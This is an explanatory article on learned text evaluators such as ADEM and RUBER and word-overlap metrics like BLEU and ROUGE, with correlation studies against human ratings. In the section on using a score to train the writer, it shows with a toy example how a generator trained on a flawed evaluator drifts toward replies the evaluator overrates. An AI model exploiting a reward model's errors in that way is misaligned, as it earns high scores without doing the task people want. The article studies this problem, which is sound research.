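# Learned evaluators of dialogue and summary quality, and what happens when they are used as rewards

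## Why researchers trained models to score text

A learned evaluator is a model that scores the quality of a text in place of a human rater. From about 2016, researchers built such models for chatbot replies and document summaries. Typically they collected human ratings of some texts, trained a neural network to predict those ratings, and then used the network to score new texts at almost no cost. Some of these evaluators matched human ratings far better than the formulas then in use. Some also gave high scores to jumbled words, stock phrases or off-topic replies when tested on them. This weakness mattered more when researchers began training text generators to get high scores from the evaluators, as developers now do with the reward models behind chat assistants.

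Researchers trained models to score text because human ratings were expensive. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) argued that researchers should always use human raters to evaluate dialogue systems, but that nobody can afford to have them rate every variant of a model, such as every combination of training settings. Most groups therefore used word-overlap metrics instead. These fixed formulas compare a system's output with a reference, which is a reply, summary or translation that a person wrote for the same input.

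### Counting shared words

BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new budget" and a system has written "the council passed the new budget". Five of the system's six words appear in the reference, so its one-word precision is 5/6. Of its five two-word runs, three appear there ("the council", "the new" and "new budget"), which gives 3/5. BLEU-2 is the geometric mean of these two precisions, √(5/6 × 3/5) ≈ 0.71, times a brevity penalty that lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. Here the lengths match and the penalty has no effect. In general:

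BLEU-N = brevity penalty × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

where Pₙ is the precision for n-grams of length n. The most common version uses N = 4, and on this sentence it collapses. One three-word run matches, no four-word run does, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Modern implementations add a small smoothing constant to avoid this. BLEU's designers meant it for a whole test set, preferably with several references per sentence, where zeros are rarer.

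ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-2 measures recall, the fraction of the reference's two-word runs that also appear in the text being scored, which is again 3/5 here. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence is "the council the new budget", which contains five of the six words in each text, for a score of 0.83.

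Had the system written "the council rejected the new budget", every one of these figures would be the same.

BLEU's inventors anticipated that people might game it. Papineni (2002) wrote that the brevity penalty acts "like a cheating detector". Without it, a system could earn high precision by outputting only the few words most likely to match. BLEU also caps the credit for repetition. A system that output "the" six times would get credit for only two matches, because the reference above contains the word twice. In a second paper that year, Papineni (2002) described this cap as a guard against systems that pad a translation by repeating a phrase from the reference.

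Scoring a text by its word overlap with a reference worked well enough in translation to become standard, because a sentence has only a limited number of reasonable translations and they tend to share words. Dialogue researchers borrowed the method, some of them by treating a reply as a "translation" of the message before it, but a message can have far more reasonable replies than a sentence has translations. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gave an example in which one friend asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A system answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", which is a reasonable reply but gets a BLEU score of zero. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) listed three sensible replies to an invitation to watch a film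 (a film is out, an assignment is unfinished, it might rain). No two of them share a word, so whichever one is the reference, the other two score badly.

Word-overlap metrics also leave out the conversation itself. Lowe and colleagues pointed out that "let's do something active" is a fine answer to a suggested cinema trip but a useless one to "Have you heard of any good movies recently?" A reference reply praising the Turing film fits both, so a metric that compares only the reply with the reference gives the same score in each case.

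### Measuring agreement with people

To find out how much this matters, researchers take a set of texts, collect human ratings and metric scores for each, and compute a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line. For human ratings xᵢ and metric scores yᵢ, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

and runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, so it asks only whether the metric puts the texts in the right order. If people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a metric scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, Spearman correlation is a perfect 1 while Pearson correlation is about 0.72.

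An evaluator's correlation with human ratings also depends on what counts as one data point. Utterance-level correlation treats each reply as a point, and summary-level correlation does the same for summaries. System-level correlation averages each system's scores into a single point. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and system-level correlations are usually higher. For BLEU in translation, Lowe and colleagues cited an early result of 0.99 over five systems. But averaging also leaves a very small sample. With four systems, a Pearson correlation must reach 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. An evaluator that only identified which system had written a text, and returned that system's average human rating, would also get a perfect system-level correlation, even though it couldn't tell the system's good replies from its bad ones.

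Liu and colleagues ran their study at the utterance level. They used two collections of conversations, casual exchanges from Twitter and technical help from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. From each they took 20 conversations and paired every one with five candidate replies:

- an utterance drawn at random from elsewhere in the test data
- a reply retrieved by matching distinctive words
- a reply retrieved by a neural network
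- a reply generated word by word by another neural network
- a new reply written by a person

Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated each reply from 1 (not appropriate) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the rest. The others had a median Cohen's kappa of about 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

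| Score compared with human ratings | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| METEOR (also credits synonyms and word stems) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

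With 100 replies per collection, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.2 to differ significantly from zero. No metric reached that level on Ubuntu, but a few did on Twitter, where BLEU-2 did best. BLEU-4, the version that dialogue papers had mostly reported, seems to do reasonably well by Spearman correlation, but only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, and the rest of the ordering came from the smoothing constant.

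The bottom row compares the average rating from about a dozen people with the average from another dozen. These averages are much steadier than any one person's opinion, so the row overstates how well an evaluator could predict a single rating. The Pearson values of 1.0 must be rounded or mistaken, because if the points lay exactly on a straight line, the Spearman correlation would be 1 too.

The 2016 paper became well known for showing how weak these metrics were, but its Twitter results were still too favorable to them. Lowe and colleagues later found that every utterance in the data began with a speaker marker, left over from preparing the text for one of the dialogue models. BLEU-2's modest correlation had come from two-word matches that included these markers. Without them, its Spearman correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.065 and ROUGE's from 0.12 to −0.083, and no word-overlap metric kept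 a significant Spearman or Pearson correlation.

Liu and colleagues found other signs that BLEU was measuring the wrong things. Removing punctuation and very common words, which hardly changes what a reply means, cut BLEU-2's Pearson correlation with human ratings on Twitter from 0.39 to 0.13. Both figures date from before anyone had spotted the speaker markers. BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for replies close to the reference in length and 0.10 for replies about six or more words longer or shorter. People rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

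The failure of word-vector scores was less obvious because they separated dialogue systems cleanly. These metrics represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and use those numbers to compare a reply with a reference. On Ubuntu, the vector average gave one neural generator 0.580 and a simpler one 0.130, with a margin of error of 0.003. A researcher who saw only those figures would have been confident that the metric measured quality, but its scores for single replies had no significant relation to human ratings. Liu and colleagues concluded that researchers should check a metric against human judgments on a new task before using it there. However, the survey left out the simpler generator, so it cannot show that this ranking was wrong.

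Defenders of older metrics such as BLEU can object to how they were tested. Sai and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Gao, Galley and Li that metrics should be compared over a whole corpus, not single sentences. Defenders can also object to the use of a single reference per conversation. An adapted form of BLEU that used several human-rated references had reached a weak to moderate correlation with human judgments on Twitter conversations, but such references are expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues also expected BLEU to do better in narrow tasks, such as when a system only has to put a predetermined message into words.

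### Fitting the score to human ratings

Near the end of their paper, Liu and colleagues suggested instead learning the evaluator from data and giving it the conversation as well as the reply. It could learn to tell human replies from machine replies, or to reproduce ratings like those in their survey. They also cautioned that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them, a concern that has held up. In that case, researchers would have to keep paying for human evaluation alongside rough metrics.

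The idea had a precedent in task-oriented systems such as telephone timetable services. In 1997, *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, proposed using linear regression to predict user satisfaction with these systems from task success and measures like the number of utterances. Open-ended chat has no task whose success can be checked, so the next attempt had to work from the text alone. That attempt was ADEM, a neural network that several of the researchers behind the 2016 study published in 2017.

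### Using a score to train the writer

A cheap score for any text has a second use. One can train a generator to raise it.

A neural generator writes one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word and then picking one. Ordinary training uses text that people wrote and adjusts the generator's parameters to make each actual next word more probable, without any judgement of quality. A BLEU score or an evaluator's rating is available only once the text is complete, and it does not show which words raised or lowered it. Calculus also cannot be used to trace the score back through the choice of a word, because a word is either picked or not.

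Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. Its vocabulary calls the generator a policy and the score a reward. The simplest method goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a reply by drawing words at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The scorer assigns one number, R, to the finished reply.
3. The procedure subtracts a baseline b, for example the average score of recent replies.
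4. If R − b is positive, it adjusts the parameters so that every word choice in that reply becomes more probable, and if R − b is negative, less probable. The size of the adjustment grows with the size of the difference.

Over many replies these adjustments add up to a step uphill in the average reward J. In symbols, with p(y) for the probability that the policy writes reply y, and ∇ for the direction in the space of parameters that raises a quantity fastest:

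∇J = average over sampled replies of (R(y) − b) × ∇ log p(y)

This is the policy gradient, which does not require R to be a smooth function of the words or to have any known form. R can therefore come from BLEU, a neural network or a person.

A toy case shows how the method can amplify an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a policy answers some message with reply A 90 per cent of the time and reply B the other 10 per cent. The evaluator scores A at 2 and mistakenly scores B at 4, so the average score is 2.2. B is 1.8 above that average and A is 0.2 below it, so each round of training shifts probability from A to B, until the policy nearly always writes B.

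Now suppose people would also rate A at 2 but would rate B at 1. This error is tolerable when the evaluator is only used to measure a finished system that rarely produces B, because the evaluator gives an average score of 2.2 where people would give 1.9. Training makes B the usual reply, so the same error on B now produces an average score of nearly 4 where people would give about 1.

A correlation study is a weaker guarantee for training than for comparison because it covers only the texts in its sample. In the study by Liu and colleagues, four of the five replies to each conversation were sentences that a person had written at some point, so the survey did not ask about fluency. Such a sample provides little evidence of how a metric scores broken sentences, which a generator can produce during training. Papineni and his co-inventors could guard BLEU against short outputs and repeated phrases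 because they could read the formula and work out in advance how to exploit it. Researchers cannot do the same by reading a neural network's weights.

Sai and colleagues noted that human scoring is too slow for either training or evaluating dialogue systems, so a learned evaluator was a natural candidate for both. By 2016, dialogue researchers were already training chatbots on hand-made rewards for qualities such as how easy a reply is to answer. Lowe and colleagues objected that such rewards capture only a few of the things that make a reply good.

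Researchers use learned evaluators to measure the quality of text and to reward the models that generate it. To measure quality, they score texts from systems trained without the evaluator, then use the scores to compare those systems or pick out good texts. They can test an evaluator for this use by checking whether its scores agree with people's judgments of similar texts. When the score is a reward, they train a generator to increase it, which changes the texts the evaluator has to score. Testing the evaluator for this use therefore requires training a generator on its score and asking people to judge the results.

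## Correlation studies of dialogue evaluators

ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model) implements a suggestion Liu and colleagues made in 2016. It is a neural network that takes a conversation, a reference reply and a candidate reply, and predicts how a person would rate the candidate from 1 to 5.

Lowe and colleagues collected ADEM's training data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers read Twitter conversations and wrote about 2,000 new replies. The researchers then mixed these with about 1,000 replies from each of three dialogue systems of the kinds used in the 2016 study: TF-IDF (retrieval by word matching), the Dual Encoder (retrieval by a neural network) and HRED (a neural generator).

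In a second round, workers rated the replies. The researchers excluded workers who failed an attention check or agreed too little with the others, and those who remained had a median kappa of 0.63. This left 4,104 rated replies, four for each of 1,026 conversations. The researchers took only one person's rating of each reply so that their budget would cover as many replies as possible.

An earlier version of ADEM's survey also asked workers how informative a reply was and how much background a reader would need. Workers disagreed too much about both, with a kappa of 0.31 for informativeness and 0.05 for background. Their ratings of whether a reply was on topic mostly matched their overall ratings. The final survey therefore asked only for overall quality, so ADEM's data contain no separate ratings of how informative the replies were.

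### How ADEM computes a score

Scoring a reply takes three steps.

1. An encoder turns each text into a list of 2,000 numbers. Lowe and colleagues had already trained this encoder as part of VHRED, a dialogue generator that learns to predict the next utterance in a Twitter conversation. It reads each utterance word by word, then reads the results in order, so that earlier turns can influence the final list.
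2. Principal component analysis shortens the list to 50 numbers by keeping only the directions along which such lists vary most.
3. A formula compares the three short lists: c for the conversation, r for the reference and x for the candidate reply.

score = (c′Mx + r′Nx − α) / β

M and N are 50-by-50 tables of adjustable weights, and α and β are constants that put the untrained model's scores roughly between 1 and 5. The term c′Mx is the sum of cᵢ × Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ over every pair of positions i and j. Suppose the first number in c is high when someone has just asked a yes-or-no question, and the second number in x is high when a reply begins with yes or no. A large M₁₂ then raises the score when such a reply follows such a question. The actual numbers in c and x don't have such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

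The human ratings adjust only M and N, and the encoder stays as VHRED's training left it. Fitting minimises

loss = Σ (score − human rating)² + γ‖θ‖

where θ stands for all the weights in M and N, and γ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The two tables hold 5,000 weights between them, and the researchers had 2,872 ratings to fit them with. Without the compression to 50 numbers there would have been eight million weights. Before fitting, M and N simply multiply matching positions and add up the results, and in that state the scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.010 with human ratings. ADEM's agreement with people therefore came from the fitting, though the fitting needed a good encoder to work with. With an off-the-shelf encoder for tweets in place of VHRED's, the fitted model reached only 0.287.

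For a given conversation and reference, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the reply's 50 numbers plus a constant. This makes ADEM quick to fit and run. It also leaves the score with no upper limit, because the score keeps rising as the reply's numbers move further in the favoured direction, regardless of the reply's wording.

Minimising squared error also pushes predictions towards the middle. Suppose raters give a certain kind of reply a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half. Always predicting 3 gives a squared error of 4 per reply, while always predicting 5 gives either 0 or 16, which averages 8. When one Twitter user asked whether the oysters had been worth the wait, the human rater gave the reply "they were!" a 5, and ADEM gave it 3.1. Ryan Lowe later wrote on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers reassess their own papers, that most of ADEM's predictions fell between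 2 and 3.

### Agreement on the test set

Lowe and colleagues set aside 616 replies for choosing settings and another 616 for the final test. No conversation in the test set appeared in training.

| Score compared with human ratings | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.051 | 0.120 |
| ROUGE | 0.096 | 0.147 |
| METEOR | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| ADEM without the reference | 0.366 | 0.363 |
| ADEM without the conversation | 0.352 | 0.360 |
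| ADEM | 0.428 | 0.436 |

ADEM's correlation of 0.436 with human ratings is much higher than that of word-overlap metrics, but still modest. A linear fit to its scores explains 19 per cent of the variance in the ratings (0.436² ≈ 0.19). Some of the remaining variance is noise that no evaluator could predict, because each rating is one person's opinion. If the kappa of 0.63 approximates the correlation between two workers' ratings, even a perfect judge of quality would reach a correlation of only about √0.63 ≈ 0.79.

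The correlation is also uncertain, since sampling error alone with 616 replies gives a range of about 0.37 to 0.50. In a separate experiment on training-set size, the correlation was 0.395 with the full training data and 0.391 with half of it, so more ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped this model much.

The version of the evaluator without the reference reply did just as well as the version without the conversation, although the researchers had argued that comparing a reply with a known good one is much easier than judging it from the conversation alone.

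ADEM's main gain came on good replies that shared no words with the reference. Human raters gave 237 of the test replies a 4 or 5. After Lowe and colleagues rescaled each metric to match the spread of human scores, BLEU-2 and ROUGE both scored 146 of those 237 below 2. ADEM scored 60 of those 146 above 4, but it scored 42 of the 237 below 2. It also gave high scores to some replies that people did not rate highly, and the researchers drew three of these at random. In a conversation comparing high-school flings with college relationships, the human rater gave the reply "king james" a 1 and ADEM gave it a 5.0. "I'm going to the beach", in answer to a question about whether it was getting light outside, got the same two scores.

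ADEM's system-level Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.954, and Lowe and colleagues concluded that it agreed well with people at both the utterance and system levels. But the system-level correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each source of replies. With so few points, a correlation must reach 0.95 to be significant, and ADEM's was only just above that.

ADEM was also trained on replies from all four sources. People rated the two retrieval systems lowest, HRED higher, and the human writers highest. A model could reproduce much of that ranking by recognizing each source's style.

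### Replies from an unseen system

Researchers want an evaluator mainly for systems that don't exist yet, and Lowe and colleagues tested how ADEM handles sources it has not seen. For each of the four sources, they trained ADEM on the other three and measured its correlation on the one left out.

| Source removed from training | Pearson, full test set | Pearson, replies from the removed source |
|---|---|---|
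| TF-IDF | 0.409 | 0.196 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.373 | 0.027 |
| HRED | 0.396 | 0.148 |
| Human writers | 0.298 | 0.148 |
| Average | 0.369 | 0.130 |

The ADEM paper concluded that ADEM could generalise to responses from every source left out of its training except the Dual Encoder. It found the HRED result most surprising, because ADEM had trained only on sentences written by people and then had to score sentences from a neural network. With one source left out of training, ADEM's average correlation with human scores on the full test set was 0.369, close to the 0.384 it reached when a random quarter of its training data was removed.

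The middle column is weak evidence for this conclusion, since about three quarters of the replies behind each figure come from sources that ADEM had trained on. The right-hand column is the real test, and its average of 0.130 is barely better than BLEU-2's 0.120 on the mixed test set. Each figure there rests on roughly 154 replies, so a Pearson correlation needs to reach about 0.16 to differ significantly from zero, and only TF-IDF's does. The Spearman correlation for the human writers, 0.216, is also significant.

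Poor generalisation isn't the only possible cause of the fall. Replies from one system may be closer to one another in quality than replies from four, and a narrower spread lowers a correlation even if the evaluator's errors stay the same size. In the simplest model, where the evaluator's score is the human rating plus an unrelated error,

r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings and e is the spread of the errors. A correlation of 0.384 means that e is about 2.4 times s. Halve s and the correlation drops to 0.20. To bring it down to 0.130, the ratings within one system would need less than a third of the overall spread. Noise in the ratings makes the fall steeper, so a smaller narrowing could be enough.

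One could separate the two explanations by computing the correlation within each system after ADEM has trained on that system. If that correlation were also near 0.130, narrow spread would be the main cause. Lowe and colleagues did not report this correlation.

The same missing figure would help to interpret ADEM's Pearson correlation of 0.436. An evaluator that returned only each system's average rating would have a correlation equal to the square root of the share of rating variance that lies between systems, so it would match ADEM if that share were 19 per cent. Outsiders cannot check the share because Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues released the trained model and its code but not the ratings. Lowe explains in a retrospective that the university's ethics board required that workers know their data would become public, and the researchers had forgotten to tell them.

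The ADEM paper left out its most damaging result on generalisation. Lowe wrote on ML Retrospectives that the team had run ADEM on the Twitter and Ubuntu ratings from the 2016 study and found no correlation with human judgement on either. They had expected this for Ubuntu, where the dialogues are technical help, but not for Twitter. At the time they attributed it to differences in how they had gathered the data, including the earlier study's use of computer science students as raters. Looking back, Lowe thought the result should have been a warning and that the paper should have mentioned it.

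The replies in the 2016 study ranged from random utterances to new ones that people had written for the conversation, and the raters agreed closely, so a narrow spread in quality can't easily explain this failure. The sample had only 100 Twitter replies, but if the true correlation were 0.436, a sample of that size would be very unlikely to show a correlation of zero.

### Short replies and stock replies

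People tended to rate short replies higher. Lowe and colleagues attributed this to short replies often being generic, and so more likely to fit the preceding dialogue. As evidence of the preference, they reported a correlation of 0.27 between length and human rating on the test set, which is presumably missing a minus sign.

The data collection made the problem worse. The researchers had told workers to write longer replies and avoid one-word answers, but Lowe recalled on ML Retrospectives that the pay was low and workers had no incentive to write more. He believed that a small group had written most of the replies as fast as they could. The workers' replies, which were rated highest in the data, were therefore also unusually short, and early versions of ADEM did very well by giving short replies high scores.

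To counter this, the researchers grouped the training replies by rating and length, then repeated examples of the less common lengths within each rating. For instance, if most replies rated 5 were short, the few long ones appeared more often in training. This made length alone a poorer predictor of the rating.

Lowe and colleagues checked whether ADEM favors replies close in length to the reference, a bias that Liu and colleagues had found in BLEU. ADEM gave an average of 2.07 to replies within six words of the reference's length and 2.02 to the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the second group mixes replies much shorter than the reference with much longer ones, so a preference for short replies could cancel out in the average.

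A student later tried something simpler, writing 84 replies by hand in seven groups and averaging ADEM's scores for each. Lowe published the results in his retrospective:

| Kind of reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Relevant, short | 3.5 |
| Irrelevant, short | 3.5 |
| Relevant, long | 3.1 |
| Reference reply | 3.1 |
| General | 2.9 |
| "Trash" | 2.9 |
| Irrelevant, long | 2.7 |

Short replies scored 0.6 higher than long ones when averaged over relevance, while relevant replies scored only 0.2 higher than irrelevant ones when averaged over length. Among the short replies, relevance made no difference. Lowe acknowledged that this was a tiny set of invented replies, unlike ordinary Twitter data, but he still found the result disconcerting and thought the repeated sampling had probably not fixed the bias. He suspected that the trash replies scored as they did because the model replaces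 words outside its vocabulary with a placeholder, so nonsense words may never have reached it. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues later attacked ADEM more systematically.

Lowe and colleagues had themselves warned about generic replies in the original paper. People often rate these replies highly because they suit so many conversations, and a model that predicts those ratings will score them highly too. Even a perfect predictor of the ratings would favour replies like "haha, that's great", because the raters judged each reply on its own and never saw a chatbot keep repeating the same answer. A survey question about informativeness might have caught this, but the researchers had dropped it because the workers disagreed in their answers.

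They suggested two remedies. One was to remove information about length from the encoder's output. The other was to combine ADEM with a classifier trained to tell machine replies from human ones. They expected such a classifier to easily detect a system that kept producing generic replies. Other researchers were already using classifiers of this kind to train chatbots.

McGill University lists the ADEM paper as an Outstanding Paper at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. As far as Lowe knew, though, nobody had used ADEM to evaluate their own dialogue system. He blamed the small, biased dataset and said a better one was the field's highest priority.

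### RUBER: an evaluator trained without ratings

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2018) does not need a dataset of ratings. It combines a score that compares the reply with a reference and a reference-free score that compares the reply with the message it answers.

The reference-based half represents each word as a vector of 50 numbers. For each position, it takes the largest and smallest values among the sentence's words, which gives a vector of 100 numbers for the sentence. The score is the cosine of the angle between the reply's vector and the reference's, so it is highest when the two point the same way. Tao, Mou and colleagues explained in a 2017 preprint that they used extremes rather than averages because common words appear in all sorts of contexts, which pulls their vectors towards zero. The extreme values therefore tend to come from rarer words, which carry more of the meaning.

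The reference-free half is a neural network. It reads the message and the reply in both directions, combines the two results, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. To train it, Tao and colleagues took about 1.45 million message-and-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese online forum. For each message q with its real reply x, they drew another reply x⁻ at random from the same data and treated it as wrong. Training minimises

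loss = max{0, Δ − s(q, x) + s(q, x⁻)}

where s is the network's score and Δ is a margin, which they set to 0.05. If the real reply scores 0.70 and the random one 0.40, the loss is zero and nothing changes. If the random one scores 0.68, the loss is 0.03 and training pushes the two scores apart. The network needs no human ratings, only conversations, which are plentiful.

This training teaches something different from ADEM's. People wrote both the real and the random replies, so the training doesn't teach the network to penalise broken grammar. But a stock phrase such as "I don't know" should come up about as often among the random replies as among the real ones, so the network should learn little preference for it. Tao and colleagues remarked that "I don't know" appears often in conversation data and may fit a message, yet makes little sense from a commercial chatbot.

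RUBER rescales the scores from its two halves to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, for example by averaging. In one of the paper's examples, somebody writes that a place seems very near, and the reference reply asks where the person is. On a scale of 0 to 2, the reply "I also think it's near" scores 1.89 on the reference-free half and 1.53 on the reference-based half. A reply asking "Where are you from?" scores 1.15 on the reference-free half and 1.78 on the reference-based half. Volunteers gave each reply an average of 1.78, and BLEU-2 gave both zero.

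Tao and colleagues tested RUBER separately on a retrieval system and a neural generator. Nine volunteers rated 300 samples, scoring each reply 0 (bad), 1 (borderline) or 2 (good).

| Score compared with human ratings | Retrieval system, Pearson | Neural generator, Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| RUBER, reference-based half | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| RUBER, reference-free half | 0.43 | 0.41 |
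| RUBER, average of the two | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| One volunteer with another, average over pairs | 0.49 | 0.47 |

These results are stronger evidence than ADEM's 0.436 in one respect, because each column covers a single system and an evaluator could not raise its correlation by recognising which system wrote a reply. RUBER had not trained on rated replies from either system. However, these numbers don't show which evaluator is better, because the two studies used different languages, forums and rating scales, and the Chinese study had nine ratings for each reply where ADEM's had one. Tao and colleagues did not run ADEM on their data.

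Tao and colleagues described RUBER's correlation as near-human, which seems too generous. The bottom row of the table compares one volunteer with one other, so both sets of scores are noisy. RUBER's figures in the table appear to use the average of the volunteers' scores, as the paper's scatter plots do, and that average is much less noisy. If two volunteers correlate at 0.49, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies that one volunteer would correlate at about 0.66 with the average of the other eight. For the neural generator, the figure would be about 0.64. RUBER's correlations of 0.46 and 0.45 are well below these. Tao and colleagues knew that averaging changes the comparison. They criticised Liu and colleagues for comparing one group's average with another's, and instead plotted a single volunteer against the rest, but the table still reports correlations between pairs of volunteers.

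Tao and colleagues also applied RUBER, without retraining, to replies from another Chinese forum, Baidu Tieba, a kind of test the ADEM paper had left for future work. Nine volunteers rated 150 message-and-reply pairs for a neural generator. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.45 to 0.36 for the average of RUBER's two halves, and the reference-free half dropped the most, from 0.41 to 0.29. ROUGE's correlation was 0.24. Tao and colleagues called this "fair transferability". The result is better than ADEM's on the 2016 Twitter data, though with 150 pairs the margin of error is about 0.14 either way.

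Later evaluators kept RUBER's approach but changed the network. *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (2019) replaced the fixed word vectors with vectors from the language model BERT, which depend on the surrounding sentence, and still drew the wrong replies for training at random.

Random replies are easy to reject, though, because they usually have nothing to do with the conversation. For *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) asked people to write harder ones that borrow words from the conversation but make no sense as replies. In one conversation, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, and a wrong reply tells the listener to push up the window and look out for a minute. An evaluator that has learned to detect shared topics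 could easily accept it.

They built their own BERT-based evaluator and trained it on 727 million Reddit conversations before fitting it to their data. It correctly distinguished real replies from random ones 88 per cent of the time. On replies from five dialogue systems, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. Its performance dropped substantially on the crafted replies.

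### What held-out agreement covers

Testing on held-out data guards against one mistake, which is crediting an evaluator for memorising its training examples. On new conversations, ADEM's scores agreed with ratings that had not been used to fit it, and the agreement was far too strong to be due to chance. For Twitter replies from those four sources, rated by similar workers, ADEM is clearly a better guide than BLEU.

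The test set otherwise matched the training set, with the same four sources in equal shares, the same website, and the same workers following the same instructions. The correlation may not hold if any of these changes, so each change needs its own test. Removing a source from training lowered ADEM's correlation to 0.130 on average. The correlation disappeared when the researchers stayed on Twitter but changed the raters and the method of gathering replies. RUBER's correlation fell by about a fifth from one Chinese forum to another.

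Correlation also misses errors that shift every score by the same amount. It therefore did not reflect the gap between ADEM's average test score of 2.04 and the human average of 2.68. A constant gap does no harm when a researcher only wants to rank systems. But if the gap were larger for one system than for another, it could reverse their order, and a correlation pooled over all the replies might hardly show it.

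A correlation also doesn't limit how wrong any single score can be. It summarises hundreds of replies, so a few absurd scores barely change it. The test replies used to calculate ADEM's correlation of 0.436 included "king james", which had a score of 5.0.

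## Correlation studies of summary evaluators

Summarisation researchers could use existing ratings instead of collecting their own, as Lowe and colleagues had for ADEM. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a yearly competition for summarisation systems at its Text Analysis Conference (TAC), and its assessors scored the entries by hand. In 2008 each system summarised ten news articles on each of 48 topics, in at most 100 words per topic. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2009) reports that teams submitted 71 entries and the assessors scored 57. The 2009 competition added 44 topics and 55 scored entries. Together the two years supplied about 5,000 scored summaries and four human-written references for every topic.

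### Pyramid and Responsiveness

The assessors scored each summary in two ways. One was responsiveness, a single rating of overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). NIST (2008) asked them to consider how well the summary met the stated need for information and how good its structure and language were. They gave this rating without consulting the references.

The Pyramid score measures content only. Annotators break the four references into content units, which are single facts regardless of wording, and weight each unit by the number of references that express it. Then

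Pyramid score = total weight of the units in the summary / highest total weight possible with that many units

Suppose all four references give the opening date of a theme park and only one mentions shark fin soup. A summary containing just these two facts has a weight of 4 + 1 = 5. If all four references share at least two facts, the best two-fact summary has a weight of 8, so the first summary's score is 5/8, or about 0.63. Clumsy sentences or a confusing order would not lower this score.

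The two scores still rank systems similarly. *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard* (Louis and Nenkova, 2013) reported a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between them over the 53 automatic systems from 2009.

### Comparing a summary with its source

Louis and Nenkova wanted to score summaries for which nobody had written a reference. They reasoned that a good summary should use words in roughly the same proportions as the articles it summarises. Their best single measure of this was the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. If P(w) is the share of the articles' words that are w, Q(w) is the same share in the summary, and A is the average of P and Q, then

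JS = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/A(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/A(w)]

The result is 0 when the proportions match exactly and 1 when the two texts share no words. For example, if the articles contain only "court" and "commandments", equally often, a summary that just repeats "court" has a divergence of 0.31, while one that uses both words equally has a divergence of 0, in any order. The measure therefore cannot detect jumbled text. The TAC summaries rarely exposed this weakness, because most systems copied whole sentences.

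Louis and Nenkova also fitted a linear regression that predicts the human scores from the divergence and other comparisons with the source, such as the share of the articles' topic words that appear in the summary. This regression is a very simple learned evaluator. For each summary they tested from the 2008 data, they excluded both its topic and the system that produced it from training, which is stricter than ADEM's main test.

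| Score | Needs references | Pyramid, system-level Spearman | Responsiveness, system-level Spearman | Topics with a significant correlation with Pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence from source (sign reversed) | No | 0.880 | 0.736 | 73% |
| Regression | No | 0.867 | 0.705 | 77% |
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.859 | 0.806 | 98% |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.905 | 0.873 | 100% |

Averaged over 48 topics, the reference-free scores ranked systems by content about as well as ROUGE. The scores were much less reliable within a single topic, and Louis and Nenkova concluded that they would not be useful for judging summaries of a single input. The regression also lost accuracy from one year to the next. When fitted to the 2008 data, it had a correlation of 0.77 with Pyramid scores on the 2009 systems, compared with 0.92 for a variant of ROUGE.

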